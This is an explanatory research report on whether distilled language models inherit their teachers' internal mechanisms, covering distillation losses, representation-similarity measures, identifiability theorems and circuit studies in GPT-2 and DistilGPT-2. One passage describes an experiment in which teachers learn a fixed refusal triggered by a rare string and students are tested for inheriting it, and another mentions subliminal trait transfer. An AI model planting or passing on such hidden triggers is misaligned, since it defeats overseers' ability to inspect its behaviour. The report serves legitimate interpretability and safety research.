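# Do student models inherit their teachers' internal mechanisms?

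## What would it mean for a student to inherit a mechanism?

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it to get a small, cheap model that performs almost as well as a large one, or to merge several specialised models into one. The student trains only on the teacher's outputs, not on its internal workings. These outputs are text that the teacher wrote, or the probabilities it assigned to each possible next word.

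Mechanistic interpretability tries to establish how a neural network computes its answers. Its findings take a lot of work to produce and, strictly speaking, hold only for the model the researchers examined. If a student acquires its teacher's mechanisms, meaning the internal computations that produce the teacher's behaviour, then much of what researchers know about the teacher should hold for the student too. A monitor that reads the teacher's activations (the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output) might then work on the student unchanged. If the student acquires only the behaviour, researchers have to analyse the student from scratch.

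### Training on a teacher's outputs

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and its usual form. They worked with classifiers, which compute a raw score, or logit, for every class and convert the logits into probabilities. The correct class usually takes nearly all the probability, but the remainders are informative. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of passing for a garbage truck, and that chance is still many times larger than its chance of passing for a carrot. To make such small numbers count, Hinton and colleagues divided the logits by a temperature *T*, which flattens the distribution, and trained the student on a weighted sum of two penalties:

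$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{T}\,\|\,q_{T}\big) + \lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,\,q_{1}\big), \qquad p_{T,i} = \frac{e^{v_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{v_j/T}}$$

Here *v* stands for the teacher's logits, *p* for the teacher's probabilities and *q* for the student's, which come from the student's logits in the same way. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they agree. CE, the cross-entropy, penalises the student for giving the correct label *y* a low probability, and it worked best with a small weight λ. The factor *T*² is there because the gradients of the softened term shrink as 1/*T*². (The original paper has a cross-entropy in the first term as well, which differs from KL only by a constant that the student cannot affect.)

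On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a small one trained alone made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities. The researchers then removed every 3 from the student's training data. After they corrected a single bias term, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities on images of other digits.

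Hinton and colleagues also argued that we should think of a model's knowledge as its mapping from inputs to outputs, not as its parameter values. On that view, a student that matches its teacher's outputs has all of the teacher's knowledge, whether or not it computes those outputs in the same way.

In a language model the classes are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model produces a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary at every position. In logit distillation the student sees that full distribution. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports distilling more than ten specialised teachers into a single student this way. The student generates its own text and is trained to match the teachers' probabilities at each token. *Motif 3* (2026) uses less compute by having each of its seven specialised teachers supply only the probability of the token the student sampled. This gives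 the student more information than plain text but less than the full distribution.

In text distillation, the student receives only text sampled from the teacher and is fine-tuned on it as on any other text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples. Other companies had pretrained these students, so they shared no weights with their teacher.

Either kind of fine-tuning can update all of the student's weights (full fine-tuning) or train only a small addition to them. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, and the layer then uses *W* + *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the addition has 131,072 trainable numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in *W*. A student trained with LoRA therefore still contains all of its starting weights, which matters for any argument about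 where its mechanisms came from.

A student can also train on the teacher's text much earlier, in pretraining, when its weights are still random. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained from random weights on 17 trillion tokens. In preparing the data, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, most by having models rephrase web pages. The corpus in *It's All Training* (2026) is entirely synthetic and derives from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles.

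The student's starting weights affect whether training runs smoothly. In *MOPD* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter student learned steadily from teachers that shared its origin. When the researchers replaced the mathematics teacher with a stronger model of a different origin, training became unstable, and in one variant it collapsed at around step 18.

### Representations, directions and circuits

The language models in this report are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP, a small network that processes each position separately. Every position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that each layer reads from and adds its result to.

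A representation is the pattern of activations a model uses to encode an input at a given layer. The small model GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token in its residual stream. For the token "bank", these numbers are different in a sentence about rivers than in a sentence about loans.

A direction is a line through that space. For example, subtracting the average activation over sentences that pan a film from the average over sentences that praise one gives a vector that points from "negative" towards "positive". If adding this vector to the residual stream makes the model write more favourable reviews, the vector is a steering vector, and the direction has some causal role in the model's behaviour.

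A circuit is a set of attention heads and MLP layers that interventions have shown to carry out a task. The standard small example is induction, in which the model sees a token A that was followed by B earlier in the text and predicts B again. One attention head marks each token with the identity of the token before it. A head in a later layer attends to the earlier B, whose mark matches the current A, and copies it forward.

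### Comparing two models

Let two models read the same *n* inputs. Put the activations of one in a matrix *X*, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, put the other's in *Y*, and subtract the mean from each column. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a score that Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for such comparisons. Its linear form is

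$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

where the double bars with subscript *F* stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when inputs that one model places close together are also close together in the other. It ignores rotation, the reordering of neurons and uniform scaling, though it does respond when one model stretches some directions more than others.

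Ignoring rotation is sensible because the order of neurons is arbitrary, but it means that a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that a finding about the teacher can be reused directly in the student. Suppose the student's activations are exactly the teacher's multiplied by a rotation *R*. CKA is then 1, its maximum, but a steering vector *v* from the teacher corresponds to *vR* in the student, and adding *v* itself may do nothing useful.

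CKA can also be high by chance. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the usual score does not fall to zero for unrelated representations, and that its floor rises with the width of the model relative to the number of inputs. For pure noise with *d* equally variable dimensions and *n* inputs, the floor is about *d*/(*n* + *d*), which is 0.43 for 768 dimensions and 1,000 inputs. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so their floor is lower, but it is usually above zero. Searching over all pairs of layers and reporting the best match raises the score further. Gröger and colleagues propose shuffling the rows of one matrix so that the inputs no longer correspond, recomputing the score many times, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores. Debiased versions of CKA also correct for width. *Comparing and Integrating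 Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) notes that different measures often give conflicting results about which systems are alike.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property of the input, such as the next number in a sequence. If probes succeed on both the teacher and the student, both models encode the property, but this doesn't show that either one uses it.

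A sparse autoencoder (SAE) breaks activations into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. One way to compare models is to run an SAE trained on the teacher on the student's activations. This makes sense when the two models share a coordinate system, for example because the student began with the teacher's weights. Otherwise a poor result is ambiguous, because the student may lack the features or may only represent them in different directions.

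All of these methods describe how a model arranges information at one layer, which doesn't determine what the model does with that information. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, proved this for networks with two linear layers, which compute *W*₂*W*₁*x* from an input *x*. For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ changes the hidden activations but leaves the outputs the same, because the two changes cancel. Braun and colleagues used this freedom to arrange the hidden representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, in a network that still solved its task perfectly. Identical hidden activations can also feed a different *W*₂ and so serve a different function. In language models, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *What Survives Distillation?*, measured a mean CKA of 0.921 between GPT-2 and its distilled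 student DistilGPT-2, although one well-studied GPT-2 circuit no longer worked in the student.

Interventions give more direct evidence about the mechanism because they show how changing the computation affects the output. One such intervention, ablation, removes a component's contribution, typically by replacing its activation with zero or an average. For example, *Distilled Circuits* (Haskins and Adams, 2025) counted a head or MLP layer as part of a circuit if ablating it cut the model's preference for the right answer by at least 20%.

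Activation patching, in the description of Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input. For induction, the clean input would contain "A B … A" and the corrupted one would lack the earlier A. The researcher copies one head's activation from the clean run into the corrupted run and measures how much of the preference for B comes back. With *m* for that preference, the recovered share is

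$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A share near 1 suggests that the head's activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching the corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the behaviour depends on the head's clean activation.

One successful patch is weak evidence for a circuit, because information may only pass through the patched location. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a circuit claim is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. Claiming that two models share a mechanism requires more evidence, because both may depend on a middle-layer head that does a different job in each. Researchers also have to show that the matched parts respond to the same changes in the input and have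 the same effect downstream. If the models' internal coordinates are compatible, researchers can test this more directly by applying an intervention developed on the teacher to the student.

### Where a resemblance can come from

If the interventions show the same computation in teacher and student, the two share a mechanism. The student inherited that mechanism only if it has it because of the teacher, and a shared mechanism could also arise in several other ways.

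A student may have the mechanism before distillation begins, because it can start with layers copied from the teacher. DistilGPT-2 started with every other layer of GPT-2. Its early layers have a CKA of 0.9998 with GPT-2's, but some or all of that similarity could come from the copying rather than from distillation. To check, researchers can run the same measurements on the student before its first training step. They can also train a second copy of that initial student for equally long on ordinary text, without the teacher signal, and compare it with the distilled student to see what distillation preserved that other training would have weakened.

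Teacher and student may instead have started from the same weights and trained separately. This is normal when a developer fine-tunes a base model into a specialist and then distils the specialist into a fresh copy of the base. The two models will be alike nearly everywhere, mostly for reasons unrelated to the teacher's outputs, so the useful comparison is between how each has changed from the base model. The matching control uses the same teacher data but gives the student different starting weights. If the resemblance disappears, it depended on the common start. This control is essential because of subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

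Alternatively, the student may have learned the mechanism from the training data, and would have learned it no matter who wrote the answers. Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested this with a simple behaviour. They trained teachers to give a fixed refusal whenever a rare string appeared in a request, then distilled each teacher into a smaller student of the same model family on 3,000 prompts, 150 of which contained the string. They trained control students on the same prompts without a teacher, using human-written answers for the ordinary prompts and the fixed refusal for the 150. They scored each student by its refusal rate on the exact string minus its refusal rate on six similar strings.

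With the string at the end of the request, distilled Llama students scored 0.910 and Llama students without a teacher scored 0.886. The corresponding Gemma scores were 0.805 and 0.771. In those two families, the 150 examples accounted for almost all of the effect, but anyone who looked only at the distilled students would have credited the teacher. Qwen students, by contrast, scored 0.513 with a teacher and 0.013 without one. Qwen students that saw the teacher's text but not its probabilities scored 0.398, so most of the teacher's contribution in that family came through the text. These scores measure behaviour, but a claim about a circuit requires comparing the same set of students.

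Finally, any competent model trained on similar text might have developed the mechanism. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA can match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting weights. Gröger and colleagues found that correcting for chance removed most of the apparent large-scale agreement between independent models. The models still agreed to a significant extent on which inputs are neighbours, even when one processed images and the other text. That much agreement between a student and its teacher is therefore not evidence of inheritance. The baseline has to be an independently trained model that never saw the teacher's outputs and is as close as possible to the student in size, architecture and training text. Only resemblance beyond that baseline is possible evidence of inheritance.

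Researchers can easily make such a baseline for small models by training one from scratch, but for large models it has become hard to find. Pretraining data contains trillions of machine-written tokens, so two models from different companies may both have learned from the same third model. The comparison will then understate how much a student inherited from its teacher.

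## Does matching a teacher's outputs force a student to match its internals?

If a student reproduces its teacher's output probabilities exactly, then under mild conditions its last layer must encode inputs as the teacher's does, up to a linear change of coordinates. Real students match their teachers only approximately, and then the usual distillation loss guarantees almost nothing about the student's internals. Another loss gives a guarantee, but only for the last layer.

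### When the outputs are identical

A language model turns a text *x* into a final vector *f*(*x*), its embedding, and stores a vector *g*(*y*) for each token *y*, the token's unembedding. The logit of a token is the dot product of the two, so the model's probabilities are

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}$$

Many image classifiers have the same form, with classes in place of tokens. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that for models of this kind, the output probabilities determine the final representation up to a linear transformation.

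The theorem requires a diversity condition, which means that the model uses its whole *m*-dimensional representation space. Formally, we subtract the embedding of one reference input from all the others, and the unembedding of one reference token *y*₀ from all the others. Then *m* of the shifted embeddings must be linearly independent, and so must *m* of the shifted unembeddings. The token requirement is easy to satisfy, since the smallest GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens for 768 dimensions.

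The proof is short. When we compare a token's log-probability with the reference token's, the normalising sum cancels:

$$\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y_0\mid x)=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

Put *m* independent differences *g*(*y*) − *g*(*y*₀) into the columns of a matrix *L*, and the second model's differences for the same tokens into *L*′. If the two models give equal probabilities everywhere, then *L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*′ᵀ*f*′(*x*) for every input, and therefore

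$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=L^{-\top}L'^{\top}$$

The matrix *A* is invertible because the embeddings span all *m* dimensions. The argument does not depend on how either network computes its final vector, so the two can differ in depth and architecture as long as they have the same vocabulary and final width.

This would let researchers transfer interpretability tools from the teacher to the student. A linear probe with weights *w* on the teacher's final layer would work on the student with weights *A*ᵀ*w*, and a steering vector *v* would become *A*⁻¹*v*. CKA could still miss the correspondence, because *A* can stretch directions as well as rotate them. For example, stretching one of two equally variable directions tenfold and shrinking the unembeddings to compensate leaves every output the same, but linear CKA between the old and new embeddings is only 0.71.

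Trained models never meet the theorem's premise exactly. Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that representations tend towards linear equivalence as models and datasets grow. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured how closely the representations of two independently trained copies of the language model Pythia-160M match. The average remaining error was 13% of the diameter of the representation space after the best linear map, and 15% after the best rotation and rescaling. Neither copy had trained on the other's outputs, so these figures can serve as a baseline for distilled students.

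### When the outputs are only close

Nearly equal outputs do not guarantee nearly equivalent representations when KL divergence measures the closeness. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that, however small a divergence we choose, there are two models at least that close whose embeddings are far from linearly related.

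An example with four tokens shows why. In the teacher, the unembeddings of tokens A, B, C and D lie in a plane at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, each with length ρ. Each input has one most likely token, and the input's embedding is a unit vector in the direction of that token's unembedding. The most likely token then has logit ρ, its two neighbours have logit 0, and the opposite token has logit −ρ. In the student, B and C swap positions, and the embeddings of inputs whose most likely token is B or C move with them.

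Consider an input whose top token is A. The teacher gives B a logit of 0 and C a logit of −ρ, and the student does the reverse. All the other logits agree, and so does the normalising sum. The KL divergence is therefore ρ times the difference between the teacher's probabilities for B and C:

$$\mathrm{KL}=\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}$$

Inputs for the other three tokens give the same value, which is about 0.18 nats at ρ = 2 and about 0.0005 nats at ρ = 10 (a nat is the unit of information when using natural logarithms).

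The embeddings don't depend on ρ, and no linear map takes the teacher's to the student's. The teacher's embeddings for A and C point in opposite directions and sum to zero, so any linear map would send them to vectors that also sum to zero. The student's embeddings for A and C are at right angles, so their sum isn't zero.

The difference would matter to anyone using a linear probe. A straight line separates the inputs for A and B from the inputs for C and D in the teacher, but not in the student, where A and B are at opposite corners of a square and C and D are at the other two. The KL divergence between the two models is still small because they disagree only about tokens to which both give very little probability.

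Nielsen and colleagues built a similar pair of models and increased the unembedding length from 3 to 18. The divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, but the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. This score is 1 when one representation is an invertible linear function of the other. They also proved that in ordinary training, if each input has a single correct label, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss with embeddings that are far from linearly related.

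Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two runs reached almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18) but arranged the classes in a different order. Trucks sat between automobiles and ships in one model and between automobiles and horses in the other, and the mean canonical correlation between the models was 0.55. However, the divergence between them was about 1.1 nats, which is not small, so the pair shows only that similar performance is compatible with different representations. This is a weaker point than the theorem makes. A two-dimensional final layer is also far smaller than that of any language model.

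In their other, more encouraging experiment, they trained 20 networks at each of several widths from 16 to 256 to label points in a plane by their angle. Wider networks had more similar representations and more similar output distributions, by a stricter measure than KL, and they varied less from run to run. So the counterexample is always possible, but training may rarely produce anything like it in large networks. That would be a result of how the networks train, since the loss alone doesn't ensure it.

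### Matching logits instead of probabilities

Since KL ignores unlikely tokens, an obvious remedy is a loss that counts them. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, studied the distance

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|u(x)-u'(x)\big\|^2$$

where *u* and *u*′ are the two models' logits, shifted so that they average zero for each input. In the four-token example this distance is ρ√2. It rises from 2.8 at ρ = 2 to 14 at ρ = 10, while the KL divergence falls almost to nothing.

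A small logit distance does guarantee similar final representations:

$$\text{mean canonical correlation}\;\ge\;1-\frac{d_{\text{logit}}^2}{m\,\mu_m}$$

Here μₘ is the variance of the teacher's logits along the weakest of the *m* directions in which they vary. At distance zero the correlation is 1, as in the exact theorem. If the logits barely vary along one of these directions, μₘ is tiny and the bound is informative only when the student matches the logits very closely.

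KL can bound the logit distance too. A weak bound holds when one of the models gives every token a probability of at least some τ, and a stronger one holds when both do:

$$d_{\text{logit}}^2\;\le\;\frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}$$

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ is at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of KL is at least 23 million. Even a student with a very low divergence of 0.001 nats could then have a squared logit distance of 23,000.

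Nielsen and colleagues compared three losses by distilling image classifiers, with five teachers and five students per teacher. One group of students minimised KL divergence, another the squared logit distance, and a third the sum of absolute logit differences. The datasets were a synthetic one with seven classes, CIFAR-100, and SUB, a set of generated bird images that each have one of 33 classes and one of 33 attributes, such as a crest colour. The SUB teachers learned both, and the researchers tested whether a linear probe could recover the attribute from each student's final layer.

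| | Synthetic: correlation with teacher | CIFAR-100: class accuracy | CIFAR-100: correlation | SUB: class accuracy | SUB: correlation | SUB: attribute accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 0.540 | – | 0.91 | – | 0.92 |
| KL | 0.580 | 0.480 | 0.515 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| Absolute logit difference | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.767 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Squared logit distance | 0.999 | 0.493 | 0.763 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.72 |

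On SUB, the KL students classified birds slightly better than their teachers, yet a probe could recover the attribute from their final layer only 6% of the time, compared with 3% for guessing. The students that matched logits kept most of the attribute information, although their loss involved only the class outputs.

A theorem supports this. Suppose a linear probe on the teacher's final layer recovers the probabilities of some concept. Under the diversity condition, the probe's weights are a combination of the teacher's unembeddings, so its output is a weighted sum of the teacher's logits plus a constant. The same weighted sum of the student's logits, plus the same constant, gives a linear probe on the student. Its error, measured in KL, is at most half the squared logit distance times a factor that depends on the weights in the sum. This factor is large for concepts that rely heavily on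 small differences between logits, so the student may still lose them.

Some of the gap in representations may come from incomplete optimisation rather than the choice of loss, because on the synthetic data and SUB, the students that matched logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL than the students that trained on KL. Nielsen and colleagues also point out that the logits of very unlikely tokens may be mostly noise, so a student that matches them would copy that noise. They have not yet tested the method on language models.

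Temperature also complicates the comparison. Their KL loss, as they define it, doesn't include a temperature, unlike the loss Hinton and colleagues use. In the four-token example, a temperature *T* replaces ρ with ρ/*T* and multiplies the penalty by *T*². With ρ = 10, the penalty is about 4.5 at *T* = 5, compared with 0.0005 at *T* = 1. As *T* grows, the penalty approaches one eighth of the squared logit distance. Distillation at a high temperature is therefore close to logit matching and probably preserves more of the teacher's final layer than the KL rows in the table suggest.

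### When the student is narrower than the teacher

A student usually has fewer dimensions than its teacher, and it may then be unable to hold everything the teacher represents. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions, by giving features directions that are not quite perpendicular. Researchers call this superposition, and it works as long as few features are active at once. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, used it to estimate how much a student of width *d* must lose. If each feature is inactive a fraction α of the time, the student can hold about *d* · *c*(α) features, where

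$$c(\alpha)=\frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\,\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

According to the minimum-width theorem, the distillation loss can't be lower than the total importance of the features that don't fit in the student. The theorem assumes that the student keeps the most important features first and that its hidden layer is the main bottleneck.

Sarkar and Deka used sparse autoencoders to measure the features of a teacher, Pythia-410M, which has a width of 1,024. In the middle of the model they found 28,665 features, each inactive about 99.2% of the time. At that sparsity, one dimension can hold about 27 features, so a student would need a width of about 1,065 to hold them all. By this estimate, a student of width 128 would have room for 3,446 features and lose the other 25,219.

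Sarkar and Deka then distilled the model into students of five widths. The loss levelled off at 1.320 nats per token for width 128, and at steadily lower values for wider students, down to 0.586 for width 1,024. The theorem predicts this order, but it also predicts almost no floor for a student as wide as the teacher. They treat the 0.586 nats as a separate baseline that doesn't depend on width. With that baseline added, the predicted floors fit the five measurements well (*R*² = 0.993), though a line through five points is a weak test. Training was also fairly short, at about 490 million tokens, and another 10,000 steps at width 128 lowered the loss by 2.8%.

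The proof covers only a single bottleneck layer, and its extension to deep networks is empirical. The argument about outputs also has a gap, because the researchers scored a feature's importance by its average squared activation, which need not reflect how much the feature affects the next token. A student might reproduce the outputs without some of the teacher's features, or with different ones.

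Sarkar and Deka also trained linear probes for six concepts on the middle layer of the teacher and three of the students. The table gives probe accuracy for the teacher and the narrowest student.

| Concept | Teacher (width 1,024) | Student (width 128) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 74.0% | 75.0% |
| French text | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Contains code | 84.0% | 86.9% |
| Sports | 96.5% | 94.1% |
| Legal text | 97.8% | 97.4% |
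| Medical text | 97.6% | 97.1% |

All six concepts remained decodable in the student, even though the theory predicts that it loses 88% of the teacher's features. Sarkar and Deka argue that enough features survive because hundreds of them support each broad concept. But the result is hard to attribute to the teacher, because individual words are enough to identify French or legal text, and a small model trained on ordinary text would probably pass the same test.

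The Pythia students lost almost nothing on these probes, unlike the SUB students, although both were trained on KL. The difference probably comes from what each task requires. A model has to recognise French to predict the next French word, but the SUB students could name the bird without tracking the attribute. Training on KL rewards a student for encoding whatever changes the likely outputs, and much less for encoding anything else.

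### Earlier layers and circuits

The identifiability theorem is about the vector *f*(*x*), not the computation that produces it. One network might add two numbers by carrying digits while another looks up memorised sums, and both could produce the same final vector. They are equivalent under the theorem, even though their circuits differ. A student can therefore match its teacher's final layer while computing it by a different method.

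Nelson and colleagues extended the theory to earlier layers, under stronger assumptions. Suppose two models compute the same outputs, and the part of each network after some layer changes distances between nearby points by a factor of at most 1 + *K*. If this part is also smooth and never sends two activations to the same place, and the activations fill a convex region, then the two models' activations at that layer agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift. The remaining error is at most

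$$c_m\sqrt{2K+K^2}\;\Delta$$

where Δ is the diameter of the region and *c*ₘ is a constant that depends on the number of dimensions.

For language models, the guarantee is too weak to use. Even in three dimensions, the constant is about 18.8. If the later layers distort distances by only 1%, the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole region, so the bound rules out nothing. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the distance condition is hard to test in practice. The result is still useful qualitatively, because it shows that an earlier layer can differ less when the later layers distort distances less.

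In *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, Han (2026) replaced every layer of the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B with random weights, keeping only the token embeddings, which also serve as the unembeddings. Han then trained one such copy, the student, only on the original model's output probabilities. The student chose the same top token as its teacher 99% of the time, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 1.02 times the teacher's. Its CKA with the teacher was 0.894. Partly randomised copies in related runs scored about 0.90 before any training, so this score is not evidence that the student rebuilt the teacher's internals.

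Another copy, trained only to raise its CKA with the teacher, reached 0.999, but its perplexity was about three million times the teacher's. The output layer depends on the coordinates of the activations, while CKA stays the same when they are rotated, so a model can score nearly perfectly and still not work. In this experiment at least, matching outputs and matching internal geometry were nearly separate problems.

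### What sampled text leaves out

These results all assume that the student sees the teacher's probabilities or logits, but in text distillation it sees only samples. Nielsen and colleagues note that training on samples from a model is, in expectation, the same as minimising KL, so text distillation has all the weaknesses of that loss. A limited number of samples makes the problem worse.

In the four-token example at ρ = 10, when the top token is A, the teacher gives B a probability of about 1 in 22,000 and C about 1 in 485 million. If a student is trained on these probabilities, a single input is enough to show that B is more likely than C. A student trained only on text would need about 22,000 samples, on average, before B appeared, and until then its data would not favor the teacher's arrangement over the one with B and C swapped.

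The training text also covers only some inputs. Han found that when the randomised Qwen model trained on text from one domain, its perplexity on a different domain was still about 10,000 times the teacher's. Adding text from the second domain to the training data brought the ratio down to about 1. Han argues that a finite set of outputs can't determine the teacher's function on other inputs, and that what the student does there has to depend on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in certain ways. Starting weights may contribute to that tendency. None of the theorems above takes them into account, though a separate theorem shows that they matter when student and teacher share them.

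## What happens to a known circuit when its model is distilled?

Two studies, one by Haskins and Adams and one by Faumi and Sumanathilaka, looked in DistilGPT-2 for several circuits that researchers had already mapped in its teacher, GPT-2. They found that the student keeps some of the teacher's attention heads in recognisable form and depends on them more heavily than the teacher does, but fails at one task that the teacher does well. Both studies treat these changes as effects of distillation, but DistilGPT-2 began with six layers copied from GPT-2, and this copying explains most of the matching heads better than learning from the teacher's outputs does.

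### Three tasks and the heads that perform them

Hugging Face, an AI company, developed DistilGPT-2 as a faster version of GPT-2. It has 82 million parameters and six layers, while GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and 12 layers. Layers in both models have the same width and 12 heads each. The label L9H1 means head 1 in layer 9, with both numbers counted from zero.

In the number task, a model continues a rising sequence of numbers. Each prompt places the numbers among unrelated words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2.", and stops where the next number belongs. In GPT-2, L1H5 encodes the previous number at each point in the sequence, and L4H4 relates each number to the ones before it. L7H11 moves this information to the final position, where L9H1, called a successor head, produces the next number with help from the MLPs in layers 9 and 10.

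Indirect object identification tests whether a model can work out who receives something. After "Mary and John went to the park. John gave a book to", the answer is Mary. GPT-2's circuit for this has 26 heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that John has appeared twice, and so do induction heads, which rely on previous-token heads. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it makes name-mover heads attend less to John. The name-mover heads attend to the remaining name instead and copy it. Negative name movers make the correct answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the main ones are missing.

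The greater-than task uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". Because a war ends after it starts, the model should favour endings above 32. In GPT-2, L0H1 and L1H5 encode the starting year, and heads in layers 9 to 11 do the comparison. The most important of these is L9H1, which attends to the last two digits of the starting year. L9H1 is also the successor head in the number task and a backup name mover in indirect object identification.

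### The number circuit in the student

Haskins and Adams scored the number task by logit difference, the logit of the correct next number minus the logit of the last number in the prompt. GPT-2 averaged 6.12, which makes the correct number about 450 times as likely as the last number in the prompt. DistilGPT-2 averaged 3.75, which makes it about 43 times as likely. When they ablated everything outside the circuit they had found, each model lost only 19% to 20% of its logit difference. When they ablated the circuit, both models gave the last number in the prompt a slightly higher probability than the correct one.

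They paired the heads by inspecting attention patterns, then checked the roles with activation patching and probes. The table shows how much of its logit difference each model lost when they ablated one head. The figures in brackets are the percentages converted into logits.

| Role | GPT-2 head | Loss | DistilGPT-2 head | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodes the previous number | L1H5 | 28% (1.70) | none found | – |
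| Relates numbers to earlier ones | L4H4 | 33% (2.03) | L2H4 | 88% (3.29) |
| Moves numbers to the final position | L7H11 | 42% (2.55) | L3H11 | 73% (2.73) |
| Produces the successor | L9H1 | 35% (2.14) | L4H1 | 78% (2.91) |

Haskins and Adams conclude that the student has fewer backup heads and depends more on each one that remains. The percentages make this dependence look larger than it is, because the student starts with a smaller logit difference. Measured in logits, the head that moves numbers matters almost equally in the two models, and the other two heads matter 36% to 62% more in the student.

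For the MLPs, Haskins and Adams compared the three directions along which each layer's activations vary most, scoring the match from 0 to 1. The student's MLP 4 resembles both MLP 9 (0.63) and MLP 10 (0.69) in the teacher, and the correct number emerges at the same stage, so they argue that the student merged two layers into one. The teacher's MLP 8 has no clear counterpart in the student. It slightly biases the model towards repeating the last number, and ablating it raises the teacher's logit difference by 0.15. They suggest that distillation filtered out this unhelpful behaviour.

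They repeated parts of the analysis on BERT, a model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and its student DistilBERT. BERT is much weaker at the task, with a logit difference of 1.17, and DistilBERT's was 0.49. Ablating the head that relates numbers to earlier ones reduced the logit difference by 7% in BERT and 100% in DistilBERT. For the head that moves numbers to the final position, the reductions were 11% and 44%. But BERT relied much more on its MLP 11 than DistilBERT did on its MLP 5, even though the two layers' activations had a similarity of 0.93. Ablating them reduced the logit difference by 77% in BERT and only 5% in DistilBERT.

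The largest pair was Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B, a student with 16 of its teacher's 32 layers. The student did slightly better than its teacher on the number task (4.87 against 4.18). Haskins and Adams only ablated components one at a time, because identifying and comparing full circuits in these models would have been much harder. Eight components each reduced the student's logit difference by at least 20% when ablated, compared with two in the teacher. Those two, the MLPs in layers 0 and 1, were essential in both models.

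The loss from a single ablation, averaged over all components, rose from 3.1% in GPT-2 to 12.2% in DistilGPT-2, from 6.3% to 16.9% in the BERT pair, and from 0.84% to 2.2% in the Llama pair. Each student has half as many components as its teacher, so we would expect the average to double if the same work were divided among fewer components. It rose by factors of 4.0, 2.7 and 2.6. The students are more fragile than that division would explain, but any model with fewer layers might be too. The study didn't compare them with equally small models trained without a teacher.

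### One task fails and another survives

Faumi and Sumanathilaka tested GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 on 1,000 prompts for each of the other two tasks. On indirect object identification, accuracy fell from 94.8% in the teacher to 35.2% in the student. Guessing between two names would give 50%, so the student systematically picks the wrong one. Its logit difference, the right name's logit minus the other's, was −0.47, compared with 2.94 for GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest, but did not test, that the student may simply pick whichever name appears more often.

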